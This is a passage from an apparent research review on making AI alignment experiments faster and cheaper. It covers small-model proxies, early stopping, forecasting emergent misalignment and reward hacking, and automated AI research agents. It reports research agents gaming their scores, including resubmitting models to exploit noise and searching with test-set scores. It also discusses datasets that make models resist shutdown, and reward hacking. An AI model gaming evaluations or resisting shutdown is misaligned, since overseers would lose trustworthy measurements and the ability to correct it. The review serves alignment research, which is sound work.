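| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly misaligned on both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent emergent misalignment requires more than 200 billion weights. Their results make a sharp threshold doubtful. Averaged over two seeds, the 70-billion-weight Llama lost more alignment than the 235-billion-weight Qwen, and it failed to count as consistently misaligned only because one result was too noisy to be significant. DeepSeek's base model wasn't consistently misaligned either, though it has as many weights as the instruction-tuned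 version.

The general trend, that larger models show larger effects, is better supported. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67. Size therefore accounts for about 45% (0.67 squared) of the variation in effect between models. Another factor may be how well aligned a model is at the start, since models with higher initial alignment scores tended to lose more.

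The training data probably explains much of the conflict with the results of Turner and colleagues, who saw misalignment in models a hundred times smaller. If bad advice is already close to what the tests measure, as Drake and Eberstadt suggest, a less capable model may be able to generalize from one to the other. The tests also differed, so a result such as "models below 200 billion weights are safe from this" would hold only for a particular dataset and test.

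### Choosing pretraining data with small models

The best measurements of how well small experiments predict larger ones come from work on capabilities. Developers routinely train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the one that gave the best results. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by pretraining models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets. They used three seeds, but stopped the second and third runs a quarter of the way through at every size except the largest.

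The researchers ranked 25 datasets by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how many pairs of datasets the small models put in the same order as the largest ones. Models with 150 million weights got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, which leaves about 60 in the wrong order. Because each model trained on 100 tokens per weight, a run at that size takes only about 2% of the compute of a full-size run.

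The accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models could rank datasets on a set of easy science questions, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only models that ranked datasets better than chance were partly trained copies of the largest ones. Benchmarks were more predictable when results varied little between seeds and differed widely between datasets.

Small models also predicted better with a more sensitive score. They nearly always fail at hard tasks such as writing code, so their accuracy can't separate the datasets. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets anything right. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of datasets from about chance to 80% on two coding benchmarks, but didn't help on two maths benchmarks.

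Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that experiments like these use the same training settings for every dataset. In practice, a developer picks a dataset and then tunes the large model's settings to suit it. The small experiment should therefore identify the dataset that does best after tuning, but a fixed learning rate may favour a different one.

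They explain the problem with a single training update. If η is the learning rate, the update changes the loss on test text by roughly

−ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how closely the dataset pushes the model in the direction that helps on the test text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss counteracts that push. Suppose dataset 1 has a = 1 and b = 20, and dataset 2 has a = 0.8 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, dataset 1 looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.009, compared with 0.0075 for dataset 2. At 0.05, dataset 2 looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0275, compared with 0.025 for dataset 1.

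The same thing happened in real training. Wang and colleagues trained one 125-million-weight model on a web dataset and another on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. Raising the learning rate slightly reversed which model did better.

They propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. They compared 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low rates. If scores are normally distributed, those correlations mean that the small models put about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs in the right order. The two teams therefore found similar accuracy for the usual method, even though they disagree about how to define the best dataset. Neither team tested models above a billion weights,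 so the evidence doesn't cover the sizes that most alignment experiments use.

### What carries over to alignment measures

The rule about noise should apply to any score, so a small model can rank alignment interventions only if their scores differ by more than the variation between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points on most benchmarks, about half the figure estimated earlier for a safety test. Ranking alignment interventions may therefore take more seeds, unless their effects also differ more.

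Recording the probability of each choice, instead of just counting choices, could also help on two-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues. This might reveal an effect too weak to change a small model's decisions. No one has tested whether it would predict a larger model's decisions. Even for capabilities, probabilities lost their advantage as the small experiments approached the size of the large one, and accuracy tended to predict better there.

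The warning about learning rates also applies to alignment experiments, but the remedy of using a very low rate may not. A very low rate shows the direction in which the data first moves a model. Alignment researchers often want to know how a model generalises after its weights have changed a lot, sometimes over several training stages, and a low-rate run might never get that far. It makes more sense to repeat the small experiment at two ordinary learning rates and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

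Better pretraining data usually improves the capabilities of both small and large models, though by different amounts, but an alignment intervention can have opposite effects on behaviour at different sizes. For example, consistency training reduced reward hacking in small models and increased it in models with 70 billion weights. Magnusson and colleagues also trained every size from scratch with one recipe, whereas alignment teams mostly use public models, whose developers may have changed the data and post-training between sizes. An apparent effect of size may therefore have another cause.

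The same behavioural score can also mean different things at different model sizes. Turner and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, so a misalignment score that counts only coherent answers covers a different share of the answers at each size. Starting rates also vary, and a model that misbehaves 5% of the time can't improve by 20 percentage points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore scales each change according to how far the rate could have moved. It also scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, and finds that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours contribute to it. Two models of different sizes could therefore get the same overall score even if the effect did not transfer from one to the other.

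### Screening on more than one model

A practical compromise is to screen each idea on two sizes from each of two families, such as the roughly 4 and 12 billion weight models from Gemma and Qwen. Each model needs its own control. If an effect grows with size in both families, size is a plausible cause. If the effect appears at both sizes in only one family, the difference probably comes from how the developers trained their models. Comparing only a small Qwen with a large Gemma couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

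If compute is proportional to the number of weights, the four models together take 2.7 times as much compute as the 12-billion-weight model alone. If the team has enough GPUs to run all four at once, it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. If it can run only two models, it should choose two sizes if its main worry is that the behaviour may be too hard for a small model, or two families if its main worry is that the model's earlier training may matter more.

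Adding a third model size makes a null result much more informative. Suppose a team tests two interventions meant to make a model admit its mistakes more often. The invented figures below are percentage-point increases over the control, each with a standard error of 2 points.

| Model size | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +1 | +1 |
| 12 billion | +11 | −1 |
| 27 billion | +19 | +2 |

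At 4 billion weights, both interventions look useless. If the team tested only that size, it would drop both, although A works well in larger models. Testing all three sizes gives the team a reason to treat them differently, because A's effect grows by about 22 points for each tenfold increase in size. B's average effect is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.9, so if its effect is the same at every size, it is probably too small to matter.

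Testing several sizes isn't always the best use of compute. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the largest, and none chose datasets better than ranking them at one size with the same compute. But many of their datasets already gave distinguishable results in small models. If no intervention shows an effect in a small model, there is no ranking to use, and only testing a larger model can show whether size is the problem.

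Even a flat trend applies only to the sizes tested. The data are still consistent with B's effect growing by as much as 7.6 points per tenfold increase in model size. The effect could also appear abruptly in much larger models, which a straight line fitted to three small models would not predict. If B matters enough, the team could run it once, with a control, on the largest model its compute budget allows.

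## When can a run be stopped early?

A team might stop a run early because the score has stopped changing. It might also stop while the score is still changing, if a predictive metric forecasts where it will end. The first decision is a mistake if a new behaviour would have appeared later in training, and the second is a mistake if the forecast is inaccurate.

### Testing a predictive metric

To test an early metric, a team needs to measure the metric's error on finished runs that weren't used to choose it. Suppose a team has ten finished runs and looks for an early metric that correlates with their final scores. A useless metric has a 5% chance of a correlation of at least 0.63 in either direction. If the team tries 20 independent, useless metrics, there is a 64% chance that at least one will correlate that strongly.

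The error also needs a baseline. The simplest is to guess the average final score every time, and R² compares the metric with that guess:

R² = 1 − (metric's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

An R² of 0.5 halves the squared error, but the typical error falls by only 29%, because √0.5 is 0.71.

### Successive halving

Suppose a team has 16 candidate datasets, and each needs an 8-hour run. In successive halving, the team starts all 16, keeps the best 8 after 1 hour, the best 4 after 2 hours and the best 2 after 4 hours, then finishes those two. The total is

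16 × 1 + 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 40 run-hours

instead of 128. Yet with 16 machines the answer still takes 8 hours, because the last two runs have to finish. The table gives the wait for other numbers of machines, assuming the team can pause runs and resume them from checkpoints without losing time.

| Machines | All 16 runs finished | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 h | 40 h |
| 4 | 32 h | 12 h |
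| 8 | 16 h | 9 h |
| 16 | 8 h | 8 h |

The control needs a machine too, and it has to run to the end so the team can compare every candidate with it at the same point in training.

Even with plenty of machines, a team saves calendar time if it can start testing the next idea based on early results from the current one. Five 8-hour runs that each build on the last take 40 hours if all of them finish. Acting on 2-hour results for the first four and finishing only the fifth reduces the total to 16 hours. But if each early result leads to the right decision 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four decisions are right only 66% of the time. Letting the earlier runs continue in the background would at least reveal the mistakes.

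### Do effects seen in minutes last?

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) tested this with 613 pretraining runs of 2 minutes to 24 hours, each on a single GPU. Each time limit had its own runs, so the short results weren't taken partway through the long runs. The score was prediction error on unseen text, in bits per byte. The main experiment used a low and a high value for each of five settings. It trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with each setting high in half of them. The table shows how much the high value of each setting changed the error, so a positive number means the high value was worse.

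| Setting | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Depth | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Width | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Share of the run spent lowering the learning rate | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The first four effects kept their signs but shrank 5- to 19-fold between 2 and 10 minutes. The fifth was indistinguishable from zero at 5 and 10 minutes, where each combination had five seeds instead of one. Larger models do badly in very short runs partly because they process less text in the same time.

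The best of the 16 combinations at 10 minutes came third of four at 60 minutes, behind a larger model that it had beaten earlier (0.984 against 0.975). In a separate set of 10-minute reruns, the larger model already had a slight lead, so it isn't clear when the order changed. A deliberately poor configuration came last at both lengths. On a second machine with a different GPU, it came second both times, so whether short runs identified it as poor depended on the hardware. The larger model kept the lowest average error on both machines at 12 and 24 hours, with two seeds each.

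In a follow-up, *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) started with 12 configurations on the same two kinds of machine and wrote down the rule for each cut before starting the next stage. Three configurations reached 12 hours. The table ranks these three by average error at each stage.

| Configuration | 5 minutes (of 12) | 10 minutes (of 9) | 12 hours (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
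| Largest model | 9th | 4th | 1st |
| Winner of an earlier automated search | 10th | 7th | 2nd |
| Smaller 8-layer model | 1st | 1st | 3rd |

Keeping only the better half of the configurations after 5 minutes would have dropped both eventual leaders. They survived because the first cuts were lenient and Chavarro Polania had reserved places for them as reference points. Each stage used new seeds, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. One of the nine configurations that never ran for 12 hours might also have won.

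Cutting configurations still saved six days. The 12-hour stage took 144 GPU-hours, or three days on two machines. It would have taken nine days if all nine configurations from the 10-minute stage had continued.

### Forecasting RL from its first half

RL scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which a team can fit to the first part of a run and extend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

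R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R_C is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of RL, R_0 is the share at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is.

One study trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and measured its score on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 updates. The researchers fitted a curve to each run's scores up to 8,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because they made the fits unstable, and extended it to 16,000. The second half of each run followed the forecast closely. Their longest run also closely followed its forecast, which used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 100,000. On a fixed set of GPUs, stopping halfway would halve the calendar time as well as the compute.

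A fitted curve can also predict that a recipe with an early lead will fall behind. In an invented example, two recipes both start at 0.2 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.40 to 0.36. They are tied at 5,000, and by 16,000 the second leads by 0.54 to 0.48. Khatri and colleagues saw this happen in practice with larger batches and longer answers, both of which slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Across three repeats of one recipe, the uncertainty in the ceiling, A, was about 0.02, so the method can't separate recipes whose ceilings are closer than that.

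The forecasts were accurate for recipes that train stably. Some of the settings that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted before that point does not predict the instability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar curves on other models and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training mixture and the kind of task.

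The larger problem for alignment is that the curve forecasts only the score it was fitted to. In the small-batch runs of Khatri and colleagues, scores on other benchmarks stagnated while the held-out maths score was still rising. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen and a Gemma model the same maths training, and on many tasks outside maths the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. A team that wants to forecast dishonesty would therefore have to fit the curve to a measure of it, which neither group tried.

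### Signals inside the model

Measuring misalignment through behaviour means generating and judging many answers at every checkpoint. Activations are quicker to read, because the model only has to process a fixed set of prompts once. Researchers can find a direction for a trait such as malice in the same way as the persona direction described earlier. Chen, Arditi and colleagues called such directions persona vectors in 2025. During fine-tuning, a team can then track

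shift = (h_now − h_start) · v

where h is the average activation on the prompts and v is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. A growing shift suggests that the trait is getting stronger, perhaps before any answer shows it.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) supports this for malice and flattery. It tests a defence that adds a trait vector to the model's activations during training on data that teaches the trait. Where the defence reduced activations along a trait's direction, the model also showed less of the trait in its behaviour. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the trait direction, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how well a vector for one trait would protect against the other. This measurement is useful for choosing a defence, but two traits are too few to estimate an error rate.

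A misalignment direction found with one dataset can also be misleading when applied to a model trained on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight Olmo model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction from its activations reduced its misalignment, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model increased that model's misalignment. A team that monitored every run with one direction could therefore misread some of them.

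Very early readings can also fail to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how far the first training update pushes a model towards misaligned answers on different groups of prompts. The reading predicted on which groups the model would later move most. But the complete weight change that made a model broadly misaligned lay closer to perpendicular to the most harmful direction than a single update on ordinary chat did. That direction is calculated from the starting weights, and a full run moves the weights too far for it to remain a good guide.

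*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used activations from before any fine-tuning to predict how harmless a model's answers to each test question would be afterwards. The researchers projected the original model's activations on each question onto 150 random directions, then fitted a Lasso, a regression that drops most of its inputs, to the squared projections. On held-out questions, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, and their conference slides report that typical error fell by 3 to 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the smallest drop goes with the lowest R², the remaining error is still about 17 to 23 points.

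This metric is also unsuited to most stopping decisions because it predicts which questions a given fine-tune will affect, not which of two fine-tunes will turn out better. The regression also has to be trained on scores from a finished run. The metric could still help a team choose a small set of questions to ask at each checkpoint. The researchers used only LoRA and examined one layer at a time.

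They found that training loss was a simpler signal. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the harmful data fell, even when they changed the learning-rate schedule. So it makes sense to compare early-stopped runs at equal loss, as when comparing adapters with full fine-tuning. The signal weakens late in training, when the loss barely changes and the misalignment scores fluctuate more.

### Forecasting from the data alone

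If a team could forecast a dataset's effect before training, it could skip the run. One way is to project the training answers onto a trait direction and compare them with the model's own answers to the same prompts:

difference = average of (h_data · v) − average of (h_own · v)

A large positive difference suggests that the data will push the model towards the trait.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast behaviour without using a trait direction. They average the model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers test questions, and use the resulting behaviour as the forecast. Their hardest cases were datasets that never mention a subject but still make a model favour it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

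| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, one has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and one has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general probably caused that drop, and the method doesn't simulate fine-tuning in general.

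In a second test, the method forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets. It correctly forecast a rise for all four, but it ranked only two of the six pairs of datasets in the right order, when guessing would get three right on average. The true rates were within 6 percentage points of each other, so some of the ranking errors may be due to noise.

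The forecasts took 7 to 8 minutes on one GPU for Qwen, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for training. For a Gemma model, they took about 11 to 12 minutes, compared with 94 to 123 for training. However, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and reported the one that gave the best result, so the result isn't a test on held-out runs. A team with a new dataset wouldn't know which multiplier to use.

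People can also try to predict a run's result by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read small datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of cases. A frontier model scored 86%, and random guessing would score 50%. Two-thirds of the datasets made the trained model more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have scored 67%, which is a better baseline than random guessing. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the frontier model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. These datasets were built to be surprising, and ordinary ones may be easier to predict.

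### Behaviour that appears late

The most direct metric is the behaviour itself at an early checkpoint, but it fails when the behaviour hasn't started yet. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout their 40-update runs on insecure code. For each model, they looked for the last checkpoint at which it was no more misaligned than its secure-code control. The table covers the seven runs that ended up misaligned.

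| Model | Seed | Last clean checkpoint | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | Update 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | Update 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | Update 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | Update 12 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | Update 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | Update 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | Update 36 | 98.5% |

Checking these seven runs at update 20 would probably have detected misalignment in only three. The task score would have given no warning, since the models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. The same Qwen model became misaligned at different times with different seeds, so a single pilot run can't show when misalignment will begin either.

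Some of the suddenness comes from the test. A checkpoint counts as clean until its difference from the control is statistically significant, so a slow rise can look abrupt. In the first DeepSeek run, though, the difference stayed near zero until update 8 and then grew sharply.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping because it avoids the misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. An early reading is correct if the developer's run will also stop at that point, but it is a false negative if the run continues.

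An internal signal that appears before misalignment begins would solve this problem. Turner and colleagues report a phase change, a short stretch of training in which the model learns the directions that cause misalignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* did not find that this signal consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

Reward hacking in RL can also start late, because training can only strengthen an exploit that the model has tried. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the grading in one answer out of 100,000, and each update uses 768 answers. After 100 updates, there is a 46% chance that it has never tried the exploit. Suppose that once it has, each update multiplies the odds of using it by 1.1. After 60 such updates, the rate is still only 0.3%, and a test with 100 answers would miss it about three-quarters of the time. After another 61 updates at the same growth rate, the model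 exploits the flaw in half its answers.

In the third kind of reversal, the measured score keeps improving while true quality gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this in models trained with RL against a learned reward, which is a second model's estimate of answer quality. True quality first rises with the estimate, then falls as the model being trained learns to exploit the estimate's errors. Measurements taken only before the peak would wrongly suggest that true quality will keep rising for the rest of the run.

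Much recent RL, including the maths runs of Khatri and colleagues, checks answers directly instead of using a learned reward, but the grading can still have flaws. The problem also applies to any search that selects for a judge's score. Ye and colleagues used a small judge model to find 9,119 datasets that seemed to cause a chosen behaviour, but 28% of them failed when a stronger judge not used in the search scored the same answers. A team that uses a predictive metric to choose among many candidates should expect similar failures and check the chosen candidates with a second measure.

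### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule needs a minimum duration, which may have to be long because misalignment can appear late. To catch all seven cases of emergent misalignment, a team would have had to continue past update 36 of 40, which would have saved almost no training. It makes more sense to stop early only for bad results. A team can usually drop a candidate that is clearly harmful halfway through, at the risk of losing one that would have recovered, but it should continue a run that looks clean before calling the candidate safe.

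Checking the rule also requires finished runs, because its mistakes can't be identified without them. If ten runs go to the end and the rule would have made the right decision on all ten, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Thirty correct decisions out of thirty would lower that limit to 10%. The finished runs should include some that the rule would have stopped.

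Finally, the team should choose the rule before it sees any scores. Checking a run five times and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 23%. In practice the rate would be lower, because successive readings of one run are similar, but it would still be above 5%. Choosing the threshold afterwards can also decide the outcome. In the second experiment by Chavarro Polania, the runner-up failed a rule that required it to stay within 0.010 bits per byte of the leader in every 12-hour comparison. Its average gap was 0.019, so it would have passed a rule that allowed an average of 0.020.

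For example, a team looking for a 10-point fall in misalignment might drop a candidate at the halfway point if its effect is more than two standard errors short of that target. With one run per arm, the standard error from seed noise is 5.7 points, as estimated earlier, so the team could drop only candidates that had raised misalignment by more than 1.4 points. With eight runs per arm, the standard error is 2 points, so the team could drop any candidate that had lowered misalignment by less than 6 points.

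That calculation leaves out any change in the effect after the halfway point. If finished runs show that the effect typically changes by 3 points in the second half, the combined standard error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and the cut-off falls from 6 points to 2.8.

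## How much time do the shortcuts save when combined?

A team that combines several shortcuts can test an idea in an hour or two instead of days or weeks. The whole project speeds up much less, because the team still has to retest its best ideas and confirm them in full runs.

### An automated search with 30-minute runs

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the clearest example in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they had AI agents run the whole experiment loop to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure, using a target model that already followed instructions and had 2 to 7 billion weights.

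Every agent repeated the same steps. It read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another AI system checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for the whole team. The search ended after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores levelled off.

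Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction following.

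The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking). For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents outscored the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, ranging from almost immediately to 14.5 hours. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to outscore the best human idea.

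As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison between the agents and the human researchers isn't fair, because the researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether you compare averages or best methods. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

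### How long one idea takes

If five agents test 150 methods in 48 hours, each method takes 5 × 48 / 150 = 1.6 agent-hours. Training would take 31% of that time, and the rest would go to reading, writing, code checks and scoring. Even if training were instantaneous, testing a method would be only 1.45 times as fast.

This estimate is probably too high for most teams. The "roughly 150" methods are per team, and the report's charts show 44 for reward hacking and up to 221 for sycophancy. In 48 hours, the sycophancy team would have spent 1.1 agent-hours on each method. Some searches also ended early, and search lengths seem to range from about half a day to two days. If the deception team tested its 163 methods in 24 hours, each method took 44 minutes, up to two-thirds of which was training.

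Chen and colleagues also ran two searches on much larger models, each lasting a week. They tried to reduce ten failures at once, using a slightly different list.

| Target model | Agents | GPUs per agent | Length | Methods scored | Agent-hours per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 billion weights | 5 | 1 H200 | Up to 48 h | About 150 | Up to 1.6 |
| GLM-4, 32 billion | 12 | 8 H100s | 168 h | 340 | 5.9 |
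| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 12 | 8 H100s | 168 h | 227 | 8.9 |

Each week-long search used about 16,000 H100-hours for the agents' GPUs, somewhat less than a single pretraining run by Tice and colleagues.

Most of the progress came early. The small-model teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search. The 72-billion-weight search found its best method on the third day, and none of the 112 methods tried over the next 80 hours beat it. The 32-billion-weight search was still improving on the last day, though it had reached 79% of its final score after one day.

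In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct a saved checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was allowed to create training data but not change the training method, to keep each round short. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%, but its training had to prepare it for far more than these ten failures.

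The time limit also affects which methods the agents can find. More than half of their methods used SFT and 28% used preference training. Very few used RL, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU. If the best remedy for a failure needs a long RL run, agents working under such a limit won't find it.

### Did the winning methods work elsewhere?

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. They did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

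The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different developer, which makes the result more convincing. But the largest model had only 14 billion weights. The week-long searches don't extend this test, because they were searches for new methods on the larger models.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on one related benchmark and −12% on another, where it made the model worse. Three larger teams that each optimised one jailbreak benchmark also had almost no average gain on the others. A team that speeds up its experiments by dropping benchmarks may therefore get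 a false positive.

The checks on general ability were fairly weak, since they could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The study also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks. In OpenAI's results with midtraining, most of the expected differences were absent after RL, which is a reason to run that test before relying on these methods.

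In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Within five days, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had closed 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. However, an idea from the agents' fast search didn't carry over to a production system.

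When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of asking the model for its own judgements was too simple, so a better version might still work. Still, five days of quick experiments had not produced a method ready for production.

### Picking the best of 150

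Searching through many methods creates selection error, because the method with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose that none of the methods works and that each measured effect contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s. On average, the best of n methods will then appear to have an effect of

c_n × s

where c_n is 1.54 for 10 methods, 2.25 for 50 and 2.65 for 150. With noise of 3 points, the best of 150 useless methods will look about 8 points better than the baseline. Noise of that size is realistic, since a test with 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points when the model gets half of them right.

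The geometric mean gives some protection against luck. With three benchmarks and independent noise, a useless method has a one in eight chance of beating the baseline on all of them. Luck also can't plausibly explain a method that closes 82% of the gap, but it can exaggerate the winner's lead over the other methods.

If the methods really do differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck. Let t be the standard deviation of their true effects. When both the effects and the noise are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is, on average,

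t² / (t² + s²)

If t is 6 points and s is 3, the winner keeps 80% of its lead when the team tests it again. If t is also 3, the winner keeps only half.

To correct for this, the team needs new measurements that weren't used to make the choice. If the developer will release that exact trained model, testing it on new questions is enough, because the released model keeps any luck from its training. If the developer will repeat the method on another model, the team also has to retrain with new seeds.

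Retesting the ten highest-scoring methods makes sense because the best one may have ranked fourth. Using eight new seeds for each method reduces the noise in each average from 3 points to 1.1, so the best of ten useless methods will appear to help by only 1.6 points. These 80 half-hour training runs would take five hours on eight GPUs, plus evaluation. Measuring the winner once more, on its own, removes the remaining bias from picking the highest score.

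Chen and colleagues similarly used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept Petri for the final test. For two failures, they also ran Petri on lower-ranked methods, with 100 conversations for each. The table gives the average Petri score on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
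| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods near the middle were about as good as the winners. Selection error could be part of the reason, but benchmark scores may also rise with improvements that don't matter in Petri's conversations. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell.

Automated researchers may also exploit noise in the scores. The study's monitor flagged 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. One such attempt reached the top three. Wen and colleagues' agents trained with many seeds, picked the best model and used it to train the next. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were using test-set scores to search for better models.

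### A staged procedure

A team can combine the shortcuts in stages, so that many ideas get a quick test and only a few get a slow one. One possible order is:

1. Test every idea with a short run on one small, finished model, and keep a generous share of them.
2. Retest the survivors with new seeds and new questions.
3. Repeat the treated and control runs on a second model of another size or family.
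4. Put the remaining treated models and their controls through a short version of the later training, including some examples that conflict with the intended behaviour.
5. Give the best idea a full run, along with a few randomly chosen rejects.

The table shows a hypothetical schedule for 40 ideas. It assumes that the team has enough GPUs to run all the tests in a round or stage at the same time.

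| Stage | Ideas tested | Ideas kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen, ten rounds of four | 40 | 10 | 20 h |
| New seeds and questions | 10 | 5 | 2 h |
| Second model | 5 | 3 | 4 h |
| Short later training | 3 | 1 | 24 h |
| Full run, with two random rejects | 3 | – | 168 h |

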